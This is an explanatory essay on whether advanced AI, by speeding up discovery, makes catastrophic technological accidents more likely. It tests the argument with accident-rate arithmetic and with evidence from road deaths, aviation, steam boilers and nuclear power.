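# Do more numerous and more powerful technologies make catastrophic accidents more likely?

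## The argument and what it needs to be true

A catastrophic accident is very large-scale harm from a technology, unintended by the people in charge of it, such as a reactor meltdown or an outbreak that starts when a technician unknowingly carries a virus out of the laboratory. People who study existential risk, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, have argued for years that such accidents become more likely as dangerous technologies multiply. Some of them now connect this worry to artificial intelligence, arguing that if AI systems take over much of the world's research, new technologies will arrive faster, and some of those will be dangerous.

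Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, writing in 2024 for a research project on the future of AI, gave the barest version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It has two premises:

1. With advanced AI, people will discover powerful technologies faster.
2. The more prevalent very powerful technologies are, the greater the risk of a catastrophic accident.

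The unstated conclusion is presumably that advanced AI makes catastrophic accidents more likely. Grace, Young and Hart don't estimate how large the effect is. They also list no counterarguments, though they list at least one for each of the three neighbouring arguments in the same wiki entry. When a longer list of AI Impacts' arguments appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reader asked for estimates of how far each argument, taken alone, would move someone's odds of catastrophe, on a scale from 0.01% to 90%.

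The first premise is a forecast that research will produce powerful technologies more quickly. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1933 that nuclear chain reactions might be possible, five years before fission was discovered. A large surge of intelligent effort might turn up several such technologies in quick succession. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues at much greater length that AI able to stand in for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It expects this to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years, though it accepts that technology can also protect against catastrophe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks a similar speed-up is likely and treats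 its dangers as a separate category, "indirect effects". One of his examples, in which people try to make humans smarter and also make them less stable, is close to an accident in the ordinary sense.

The second premise predates the current interest in AI and makes sense without it. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a think-tank report for the American national security community, warned that introducing complex, opaque and novel technologies would produce accidents, and that military superiority would not help, because deterrence "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". It added that nobody can reliably estimate the resulting risks.

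### Accidents, power and prevalence

An accident is harm that the people in charge did not intend, while misuse is harm that someone intends. A researcher who infects herself while working on a vaccine has had an accident, and a terrorist who releases the same virus has misused it.

Some cases have features of both accidents and deliberate acts. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had broken out and considered launching a nuclear torpedo, but a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him against it. The launch would have been deliberate, but it belongs with the accidents because it would have resulted from the captain's mistake and would likely have led to a war that nobody had decided to start. Since he didn't launch the torpedo, the incident is a near miss, meaning an event that could have become a serious accident.

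The distinction between accidents and misuse matters because most of the concern about AI and dangerous technologies is about misuse. AI Impacts quotes three people in support of the general worry about catastrophic tools, and all three passages are about malicious users. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also discusses weapons and great-power rivalries mostly in terms of deliberate use. These sources may be right about misuse, but they lend little support to a claim about accidents.

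Risk estimates can also combine accidents and misuse. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts with an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a global pandemic from an accident in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens at 0.002% to 0.1%. It doubles this to allow for misuse, then multiplies by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. Accidents account for only half of the resulting risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

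"Catastrophic" needs a threshold, and writers set it at very different levels, from thousands of deaths to a global pandemic to the end of humanity. AI Impacts is concerned with the last of these. A good record of avoiding accidents that kill thousands is some evidence about accidents that could kill everyone, but probably not much, since the worse accidents may happen in different ways.

In this argument, a technology's power is the largest harm it could do if it failed, regardless of how useful it is. By this definition, a sample of smallpox is very powerful even though it is of little use to most people, and a good translation program has little power even though it is useful.

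That leaves prevalence, which can mean more kinds of powerful technology, more units of each kind, or more people and organisations operating them. These can change independently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses atomically precise manufacturing, a still hypothetical way of building objects atom by atom, which would be a new kind of technology. It also discusses an economy so large that states could multiply their nuclear arsenals, which would mean more units of an old kind. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) counts only about two people able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though each commands thousands of warheads. For an equally destructive future genetic technology, his rough estimate is up to 180,000 people, the number who had published at least five papers on genetic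 techniques in eight years.

Faster discovery leads directly only to new kinds of technology. More units also require factories and buyers, and more operators require access. The broader argument in AI Impacts has a separate premise that AI will widen access, but the accident version doesn't. The accident version therefore has a gap between its two premises, since someone who accepts the first still has to explain how a discovery becomes prevalent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats proliferation to more actors and dangerous new technology as separate factors that worsen the risks from AI.

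### Counting accidents

A little arithmetic makes the second premise precise enough to check. For a given technology, let N be the number of units at risk (reactors, laboratories, flights), λ the number of accidents per unit per year, and q the share of accidents bad enough to pass the chosen threshold. Then:

expected catastrophic accidents per year = N × λ × q

With several technologies, one works out this product for each and adds them up. The chance of at least one catastrophic accident in T years is:

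1 − exp(−N × λ × q × T)

The exponential comes from multiplying together the probabilities that each unit gets through each year without a catastrophe. For one unit in one year, that probability is 1 − λq. For all N units over T years, it is (1 − λq)^(NT), which is very nearly exp(−NλqT) when λq is small.

Researchers on laboratory safety already calculate risk this way. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) started from four undetected or unreported infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at American facilities registered to handle dangerous agents, so λ was about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape. They put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic, which is q here, between 1% and 30%. The chance of a pandemic over the decade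 would then be between 0.2% and about 6%.

Their worst case used a higher λ of 2.4%, from a federal assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas. This raises the chance of at least one escape to 91%, which they multiplied by 30% to get their headline figure of 27%. That multiplication undercounts the risk, because the ten laboratories would average 2.4 escapes over the decade, each with its own chance of starting a pandemic. The formula gives about 51%.

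Suppose an invented technology has 1,000 units, with one accident per hundred unit-years, and one accident in a thousand is catastrophic. There are then ten accidents a year and an average of one catastrophe per century, so the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is about 39%. If the technology spreads to 10,000 units while better engineering cuts the accident rate per unit to a quarter, that chance rises to about 71%, even though each unit is four times as safe. The table shows other scenarios.

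| Case | N | λ | q | Accidents per year | Chance of a catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 39% |
| Tenfold N, λ cut to a quarter | 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 25 | 71% |
| Tenfold N, λ cut to a tenth | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 | 39% |
| Tenfold N, λ and q both cut to a quarter | 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 25 | 27% |
| Tenfold N, λ cut to a twentieth, q up fivefold | 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 5 | 71% |

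If the number of units grows tenfold, the risk rises unless λ × q falls at least tenfold. The second premise is therefore an empirical claim, which may hold for some technologies or decades but not others. Falling accident rates are evidence against it, and growing severity is evidence for it. In the last row of the table, the number of accidents halves but the chance of a catastrophe still rises from 39% to 71%, so a count of accidents alone cannot show whether the premise is true.

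New kinds of technology work differently, because each adds a term to the sum. If a second technology is added to the first at its starting point, with only 100 units and the same accident rate, but with one accident in a hundred catastrophic, it adds as much risk as the first and raises the 50-year chance of catastrophe from 39% to 63%. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) reaches the same result by considering the fraction of civilisations that survive several independent threats. That fraction is the product of the fractions that survive each threat, so each extra threat lowers it. The premise comes closest to being true by arithmetic alone when prevalence means the number of kinds of technology. It can still fail, because a new technology may replace a more dangerous one or make accidents with others less harmful.

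More operators can change λ as well as N. CNAS expected proliferation to give destructive power to people with lower safety standards and less money for safety than the American military. If that happened, the average accident rate would rise as the technology spread.

One can also count an AI system as an operator. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) treats a superintelligence as one more actor able to end civilisation, and calculates that even if it were a hundred times as likely to do so as a human molecular biologist, it would add no more risk than an increase in the number of biologists from 3,000 to 3,100. This leaves out the effect AI Impacts has in mind, which is that an AI system that discovers new technologies would add terms to the sum, and might add human operators to each term.

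The share of accidents that become catastrophic depends partly on the precautions people choose. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated what happens after one laboratory worker catches a virus resembling the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, in a network of 1,000 people. With no routine testing, 42% of these initial infections grew into outbreaks of 50 or more. Weekly tests reduced this to between 20% and 30%, depending on the quality of the tests and the delay before isolation. Fifty infections is far short of a pandemic, but the mechanism is relevant because testing makes each initial infection less likely to cause a large outbreak without changing how often initial infections occur.

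Both λ and q can be very hard to estimate for rare events. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, cites two estimates that started from the same data. One implied a pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, while the other, which factored in special safety precautions, implied one every 33 billion years.

### Where the accounting can go wrong

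The formula assumes that accidents are independent, but real accidents may share a cause, such as a design flaw present in every unit or a crisis that strains every operator in the same week. If the expected number of catastrophes stays the same but they come in clusters, the chance of at least one goes down and the chance of several together goes up. Clustering can also raise q when several failures that people could have handled one at a time happen at once.

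Dependence causes larger errors when it is overlooked in the estimate of λ. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If one mistake can defeat all of them, the rate is closer to once in a hundred. The official assessment of the Kansas laboratory seems to have had this problem. Klotz and Sylvester recount that the Department of Homeland Security lowered its estimate of the chance of an escape over the laboratory's 50-year life from over 70% to 0.11%, and that a National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, partly for its "inappropriate treatment of dependencies".

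The formula also assumes constant rates. If one knows how the rates change, this is easy to fix by adding up Nλq year by year instead of multiplying by T. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does a simple version of this by splitting the years from 2023 to 2100 into a baseline period and a later, more dangerous one, giving each its own yearly probability, and multiplying the chances of getting through each. The correction can be large. In the model Sotos uses, where one parameter corresponds to N and another combines λ and q, a civilisation's median survival time falls from 600 years with a constant number of actors to about 190 if that number grows by 1% a year.

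Uncertainty about the rate is a separate problem from changes in it. Sotos calls his results a best case because, he argues, any spread around the average probability would shorten survival. That is true if some actors are more dangerous than others, but not if the uncertainty concerns all of them together. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is 1%, as in the example above, but the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is 33% instead of 39%, because there is an even chance that the world is quite safe.

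Some unintended harm also involves no accident, so it would not appear in a count of accidents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if fusion reactors produced half as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight, their waste heat would warm the planet by around 25 degrees, even if every reactor worked as designed.

### The main objections

- Accident rates tend to fall as a technology spreads, perhaps fast enough to cancel the growth in units.
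- If AI contributes general cognitive labour, it should also hasten the work that protects people from dangerous technologies, as AI Impacts notes against a neighbouring argument.
- Many technologies speed up technological progress, and it is not clear that AI is worse than the others.
- Developing a potentially catastrophic technology does not make its deployment highly likely, according to AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.
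- Technologies catastrophic enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI.
- People may already be able to do so much damage that there is little room for AI to add to the risk, which is the view in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*.
- An argument that identifies an effect without its size gives no idea of how much anyone should worry.

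## Whether accident rates fall as a technology spreads

The best-documented objection to the argument is that people get better at using a technology the more they use it. Cars and airliners are far safer per mile or per flight than in their early decades. Steam boilers exploded about every other day in the United States in 1880, but now rarely kill anyone. Very powerful technologies could likewise become much more common without causing more catastrophes, if their accident rates fall faster than their use grows.

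### How fast the rate has to fall

In a simple model, the accident rate per unit, λ, is proportional to N^(−b), where N is the number of units and b measures how quickly each unit gets safer as N grows. The total number of accidents, N × λ, is then proportional to N^(1−b).

If b is 0, the accident rate per unit stays the same, so ten times as many units means ten times as many accidents. If b is 0.5, tenfold growth makes each unit about three times as safe, but total accidents still roughly triple. If b is 1, the total stays the same, and it falls only if b is above 1. Catastrophic accidents change in the same proportion as total accidents, as long as the share of accidents that are catastrophic (q) stays constant.

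The exponent b describes a pattern but doesn't explain it. Rates usually fall because of things people do over time, such as fitting better brakes, and N happens to grow over the same years. Even if the number of accidents had nothing to do with the number of units, dividing it by a growing N would still produce a falling rate, with b exactly 1.

### Road deaths

The classic case is road traffic. Smeed (1949), in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*, compared accident rates in different countries. From this work came a formula for road deaths, which according to *Macro models of casualties in road transport* rested on data from 20 countries:

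D = 0.0003 × (N × P²)^(1/3)

D is the number of deaths a year, N the number of registered vehicles and P the population. Dividing both sides by N gives the deaths per vehicle:

D/N = 0.0003 × (N/P)^(−2/3)

For a constant population, b is therefore 2/3. If the number of vehicles grows tenfold, deaths per vehicle fall by a factor of about 4.6, while total deaths rise by a factor of about 2.15. A country of 50 million people would have about 7,000 road deaths a year with 5 million vehicles and 15,000 with 50 million.

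Koren and Borsos (2009), in *GDP, vehicle ownership and fatality rate*, remark that people mostly cite Smeed for the falling death rate per vehicle and pay less attention to the rising total number of deaths. The argument about catastrophic accidents depends on the total, so Smeed's formula supports that argument.

The formula then stopped being accurate in rich countries. In the United Kingdom it predicted roughly the right number of deaths until about 1966, after which the prediction kept rising while actual deaths fell. By 2000 it predicted about four times as many deaths as occurred.

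Koren and Borsos fitted a different curve to data from 139 countries in 2007. If v is the number of vehicles per person, then:

deaths per 100,000 people = 230 × v × e^(−4.4v)

The 230v term represents the risk from having more vehicles. The exponential term represents safer vehicles and roads, better education and stricter enforcement, which generally accompany growing traffic. At 0.1 vehicles per person, the curve gives about 15 deaths per 100,000 people, close to the 14 from Smeed's formula. At 0.6 vehicles per person, it gives about 10, compared with 25 from Smeed's formula. The curve peaks between 0.20 and 0.25 vehicles per person.

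On this curve b equals 4.4v, so it rises from 0.44 at 0.1 vehicles per person to 1 at about 0.23 and 2.6 at 0.6. The countries in Smeed's data had between 0.01 and 0.23 vehicles per person, so he could hardly have predicted the fall.

Koren and Borsos think deaths fell because, past a certain threshold, a society can afford to put more effort into road safety, and does. They cite a study by Kopits and Cropper, which found that deaths per person start to fall at an income of about $8,600 a year in 1985 prices, a level that New Zealand reached in 1968 and South Korea in 1994. But growing richer doesn't guarantee the improvement. The United States had very high vehicle ownership and a poor safety record for a rich country. A group of 12 countries with roughly average incomes, including Russia, Iran and Mexico, had 2.2 times the average number of deaths per person. Koren and Borsos warn that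 a country has to do a lot to follow these trends, which are not laws of nature.

Comparing countries in a single year gives only weak evidence of how one country changes over time. However, the same kind of curve also fits European countries from 1970 to 2007, with a peak at about 0.19 cars per person. It seems that b can exceed 1, though on the roads this took decades, and deaths rose in the meantime.

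### Commercial aviation

Aviation has done better than the roads. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the risk of death per passenger boarding on commercial flights fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, making it about 39 times lower. The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, or by half every decade. These figures include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

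Deaths would have stayed level only if boardings had grown 39-fold. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025. A thirty-ninth of that is less than 130 million, and airlines in the 1970s carried well over twice that number a year. Boardings therefore grew less than 39-fold and deaths fell, which means b has been above 1 for a long time.

The trend has been less steady in the last few years. ICAO (2025) reported that accidents on scheduled flights rose from 66 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, and deaths from 72 to 296. Its next report, from July 2026, shows that accidents fell to 85 in 2025 even though there were more flights, and fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4. Deaths still rose, to 387, and 260 of them were from one crash. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after taking off from Ahmedabad in June 2025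 and crashed, killing all but one of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, covers a different set of flights and counts eight fatal accidents in 2025, one more than the year before. Its fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate for accidents of all kinds has nearly levelled off, though. It was 1.27 per million flights over the past five years and 1.31 over the past ten, according to IATA's full tables. These figures may understate the progress, because IATA hasn't adjusted its main damage threshold of $1 million for inflation since 2005, so it now counts some accidents that would once have been too minor to include.

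A single plane crash can account for most of a year's airline deaths, but it usually can't kill more than a few hundred people, so the long-run average is a useful measure of whether flying is getting safer. If a technology had no such limit, one accident could kill more people than all the earlier safety improvements had saved.

The average also includes operators with very different death rates. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three groups by their safety records, and in 2018–2022 the worst group had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the best. Airlines in all three groups can buy similar aircraft and read the same accident reports. The gap gives some support to CNAS's worry that powerful technologies will spread to people with lower safety standards, although deaths per boarding also fell by about half in the worst group.

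Crash statistics leave out some of the harm that flying did in those years. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that the spread of Covid-19 on planes led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. According to IATA's figures, about 990 people died on board in accidents from 2021 to 2025. Decades of learning from crashes had reduced the risk of dying in one but had done little to prevent infection.

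### Steam boilers

A steam boiler heats water under pressure and explodes if its metal gives way. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, studied explosions on steamboats on the western rivers of the United States from 1825 to 1860. They combined records of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Their yearly figures give the following totals and exponents, with Smeed's formula for comparison.

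| Record | Growth in exposure | Fall in rate | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smeed's formula, tenfold vehicles | 10 times | 4.6 times | 0.67 | Deaths rise 2.15 times |
| Steamboat explosions, 1825–29 to 1856–60 | 30.5 times | 21 times | 0.89 | 17 to 25 |
| Steamboat explosion deaths, 1825–29 to 1856–60 | 30.5 times | 6.7 times | 0.56 | 88 to 402 |
| Steamboat explosions, 1848–52 to 1853–57 | 1.5 times | 3.5 times | 3.3 | 69 to 29 |

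Over the whole period, the chance of an explosion per mile of steamboat travel fell by a factor of about 21, but there were still more explosions at the end than at the beginning. Deaths rose much more than explosions did. The average explosion killed about five people in the late 1820s and 16 in the late 1850s, presumably because the boats had become larger and more crowded.

By contrast, explosions fell sharply after 1852, probably because of a safety act Congress passed that year. Under an earlier act, passed in 1838, boat owners paid inspectors $5 for each inspection. That act set no criteria for the inspections, and Langlois and colleagues detected no effect on explosions. The 1852 act created a federal inspection service, whose inspectors tested every boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and could license engineers and pilots. In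 the five years after the act, travel was almost 50% higher than in the five years before, but explosions fell by more than half, and deaths fell from 899 to 232.

Langlois and colleagues attribute only part of the decline to the act. The explosion rate had been falling since the 1820s without effective regulation. They estimate that without the act or other changes, the rate would have been over four times as high in 1853 but less than twice as high by 1860. They suspect that the federal government did more for safety by paying for research and spreading the results than by making rules.

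Britain had no comparable inspection of factory boilers, and its safety record was much worse. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 104 recorded explosions and 209 deaths for the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths for the 1860s. Deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines, which would make b negative. Better recording explains some of the increase, but Bartrip still sees a serious and growing problem. Boilers ran at higher pressures than in the eighteenth century, and some operators put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure further.

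A parliamentary committee decided against compulsory boiler inspection in 1871. On 18 June 1895, the President of the Board of Trade said that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871 (Hansard). He admitted that he had no certain figure for the number of boilers, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that people learned much about preventing explosions.

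Land boilers in the United States also kept exploding for a long time. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, an 1881 article in Scientific American, reports an insurance company's count of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives 159 explosions for that year. The engineering manual *Steam* describes the yearly toll as roughly flat over the decade to the late 1880s. ASME conceived its boiler code in 1911.

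By the 1990s, boilers and similar vessels were killing just under 13 people a year in all of North America, according to the trade publication ACHR News. This twentyfold fall took a century, during which electric motors replaced many steam engines, so the code does not account for all of it.

### How people learn from accidents

The steamboats are a good example of the process, partly because it was slow enough for each step to be visible.

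1. An accident happens. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people.
2. Someone investigates. The Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, whose researchers went as far as blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen.
3. The findings reach the people who need them. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report of his own, with a print run of 10,000.
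4. Someone changes the design or the rules. The pumps that fed water to the boilers used to stop whenever the boat did, so boilers could run dangerously low at the dock, which is where most explosions happened. Shortly before 1852, many owners installed separate pumps that kept working. The 1852 act then required an adequate supply of water.
5. Someone checks. This was the job of the new inspectors, with their annual pressure tests.

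All this took 22 years, and a failure at any step can stop the process. In Britain the main failure was in the investigations. Until the 1880s, only coroners' inquests investigated factory boiler explosions, and only when someone had died. Bartrip quotes the engineer William Fairbairn, who complained that juries knew nothing about boilers and almost always found the death accidental, which owners often took as permission to carry on as before.

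Aviation has the most developed version of this process, but it has gaps too. IATA found that states completed only 63% of the reports on accidents in 2019–2023 in line with their treaty obligations. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate of any region, the figure was 19%. Completing reports evidently isn't enough to keep accident rates low, because the former Soviet countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States completed 81%, more than any other region, and still had the second-highest accident rate over the past five years.

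The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning this way in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that nobody can foresee most of the ways a new technology will go wrong, so people have to find out by trying it. He thought many different people should run small trials, because the errors are then small too, and others can copy whatever works. The alternative, which he called trial without error, is to forbid anything that hasn't first been shown to be safe. Wildavsky thought this would leave people in more danger, because new technologies often prevent harm as well as cause it, and a ban gives up that protection. Unless a danger was well understood in advance, he preferred to invest in a general ability to recover from surprises.

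The early debate about steamboats fits his view fairly well. In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people, a bill in the House of Representatives proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers. Langlois and colleagues point out that until 1832 low-pressure boilers had injured more people. A ban could have ruled out the engines best suited to the western rivers without making much difference to safety. But Bartrip blames high pressure for many of the British explosions, so a ban wasn't a foolish idea.

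### What this kind of learning requires

Wildavsky's case is strong for boilers and aeroplanes, but it relies on conditions that a rare and very destructive technology might not meet.

**The accidents have to be survivable.** Learning from accidents can't prevent the first one. If the first serious accident kills everyone, there is no later period in which the rate can fall. If it starts a pandemic that kills millions, the survivors will probably learn a lot, but that won't make up for the deaths. People can still use smaller failures and near misses to learn how to prevent large accidents, provided that the large ones start in the same way.

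**There have to be many repetitions.** Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents to learn from. The boiler inspectors' National Board recorded 2,087 incidents in North America in 1996, most of them presumably minor. If a technology with 100 units ran for 30 years without an accident, its operators would still know very little about whether it was safe enough. The true accident rate could plausibly be as high as one per 1,000 unit-years, or one accident every ten years on average across the 100 units. Even at that rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no accidents in 3,000 unit-years.

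**The design has to be fairly stable.** Langlois and colleagues think it helped that steamboat builders had settled on one basic type of engine by the end of the 1830s, because a lesson from one boat then applied to the next. The first premise of the argument matters here. If AI makes discovery much faster, people may replace a technology before they have learned to use it safely, and more technologies will be at the stage cars had reached in Smeed's day, when deaths were still rising. AI might also speed up accident investigations, but people would still need time to gain experience of a technology in ordinary use.

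**People have to report what went wrong.** A plane crash or factory explosion is hard to hide, much harder than an accident in a secret weapons programme. Some accidents go unnoticed even by the people involved, like the laboratory infections that Klotz and Sylvester counted.

**For accident rates to fall, someone has to be able to enforce safety changes.** This may be easier with a rare technology, since a handful of facilities are easier to inspect than 150,000 boilers. In aviation, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, although careful airlines may be more likely to sign up. But if governments operate the technology, there may be no higher authority that can force them to make changes. Even in civil aviation, ICAO lists resolving known safety problems among the weakest areas of national oversight.

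Cars, airliners and boilers may also be unrepresentative examples, because technologies often become widespread once they are safe enough for people to want them, and those that stay too dangerous, such as hydrogen airships, tend to disappear. This partly supports the objection, since a very dangerous technology might never spread. But this selection works best when the people at risk decide whether to use the technology. Bartrip's article opens with a boiler explosion at a bobbin factory that buried 25 children from the school next door and killed eight of them. The children had no say in whether the factory used a boiler, just as most people would have no say in whether a laboratory or a government risked causing a pandemic.

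A very destructive technology could still become safer before it has an accident. The annual test in the 1852 act let inspectors find bad boilers without killing anyone, because water hardly compresses and a weak boiler full of cold water tends to leak or split instead of exploding. Engineers may be able to devise a similarly harmless way to make some powerful technologies fail, but it is hard to see what a full test would be for a pathogen that spreads between people.

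## Whether the worst accidents get worse: civil nuclear power

A lower accident rate doesn't make catastrophes rarer if the remaining accidents are more severe. Civil nuclear power is the best-studied technology in which accidents may have become less frequent but more severe. It has had three major reactor accidents. In 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and part of the reactor core melted. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and contaminated large areas of Europe. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power for the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted.

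### Fewer accidents, but some very large ones

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, listed 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014. They counted any unintentional event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of property damage, and included mines, fuel factories and reprocessing plants as well as reactors. They estimated the cost of each accident in 2013 dollars by adding up destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. Small accidents often go unreported, so most of the analysis covers events that cost at least $20 million.

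To find the trend, they assumed that these events happen independently. The number in a given year then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of N × λ, where N is the number of reactors in operation. Fitting λ to the years from 1970 to 2014 gives:

λ = 0.0156 × e^(−0.049 × (year − 1970))

With a single trend, the rate falls by almost 5% a year, from about 1.6 events per 100 reactors in 1970 to 0.2 in 2014. But the model fits better with separate trends before and after Chernobyl. Most of the improvement then comes from a single drop around 1986, from about 1.0 to 0.4 events per 100 reactors, and neither period has a statistically significant trend. Wheatley and colleagues settled on a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor per year for 2014, or about one event a year among the 388 reactors then running.

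Among events that cost at least $20 million, the median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the most expensive events became more expensive. Before 1980, the highest cost was $8.2 billion, from a 1957 event at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. Three later events cost more, including Chernobyl at $32 billion and Fukushima at $166 billion. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

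### What a heavy tail does to the average

The costs after 1980 roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which:

share of events that cost more than x = (u / x)^α

Here u is the threshold of $20 million and α is an exponent estimated from the data. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more of the damage coming from a few events. Wheatley and colleagues estimated α at about 0.55. The table compares this with an exponent of 1.5, which would still allow some large accidents.

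| Cost of the event | Multiple of the threshold | Share costing more, α = 0.55 | Share costing more, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10 | 28% | 3% |
| $2 billion | 100 | 8% | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 1,000 | 2% | 0.003% |
| $166 billion (Fukushima) | 8,300 | 0.7% | 0.0001% |

If one event a year exceeds the threshold, an accident as costly as Fukushima would be expected about every 140 years with an exponent of 0.55, and about every 750,000 years with an exponent of 1.5.

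When α is below 1, the average of past losses is a very poor guide to future ones. At 0.55, events ten times as costly are 28% as common, so each tenfold step up in cost adds 2.8 times as much to the average as the step below it. These additions keep growing, so the average is mathematically infinite. At 1.5, each step adds only about a third as much as the one before, and the average is finite.

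No real accident can do infinite damage, but the average cost depends on how large the worst possible accident is. If nothing worse than Fukushima is possible, the average event on this curve costs about $1.4 billion. If the worst possible accident is ten times as costly as Fukushima, the average is $4 billion, and if it is a hundred times as costly, $11 billion. The accident record doesn't show which limit is right. Total losses up to 2010 were well under half of the total a year later, which included Fukushima.

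When accident costs have a heavy tail, the worst accident on record can also get much worse as a technology spreads, even if the reactors haven't changed, just because there are more accidents. The largest of n accidents typically costs around u × n^(1/α). If ten times as many reactors had ten times as many accidents, the worst would typically cost about 66 times as much, up to whatever limit exists on the cost of a single accident.

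*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger 2018, first released in 2013) suggests a simple reason why nuclear losses might follow this pattern. In its model, an accident passes through a series of stages, and each stage has some chance of leading to another that multiplies the damage. If every stage multiplies the damage by ten and 28% of accidents get past each stage, α is 0.55. To raise α to 1.5, operators would have to stop 97% of accidents at each stage instead of 72%. Preventing accidents from starting would reduce λ but would not change α.

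Sornette and colleagues think this is roughly what the industry has done. In an older list of 99 events, they found that the rate of accidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, while the spread of losses hardly changed. Safety measures had apparently prevented many accidents but had not made those that still happened easier to contain.

### Did the tail really get heavier?

Sornette and colleagues compared the losses before Three Mile Island, between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and after Chernobyl, and found no statistically significant difference. This conflicts with the 2015 analysis, in which the tail became much heavier around 1980. A statistical test in that analysis gave only a 1.5% chance of such a large difference if the costs before and after 1980 came from the same distribution. But the test compares whole distributions, so its result may mostly reflect the much lower median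 after 1980 rather than the heavier tail.

The claim about the tail rests on very few events. In the 2015 list, three events cost over $10 billion, and all three came after 1980. If those three had fallen at random among the 103 events above the $20 million threshold, all of them would have come after 1980 about 18% of the time.

The catastrophic share, q, went down if the threshold is $1.3 billion, although it went up at $10 billion. Of the 15 costliest events in the list, which all cost at least $1.3 billion, 11 happened before 1980. Those 11 made up 25% of the events above $20 million in that period, while the other four made up 7% of the later ones. This fall is doubtful, though, because seven of the 11 early events took place at Rocky Flats, Sellafield in England and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, sites that governments had built to make nuclear weapons. Without those seven, the early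 share would be about 11%.

Later work has also changed the cost figures a great deal. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, expanded the list to 216 events. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, started a much larger collection, which they consider far better than the earlier one. In the table, the 2015 and 2016 figures are in 2013 dollars and the 2018 figures are in 2017 dollars.

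| | 2015 list | 2016 list | 2018 database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 174 | 216 | 870 |
| Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion | about $11 billion | $110–225 billion |
| Chernobyl | $32 billion | about $259 billion | $213–356 billion |
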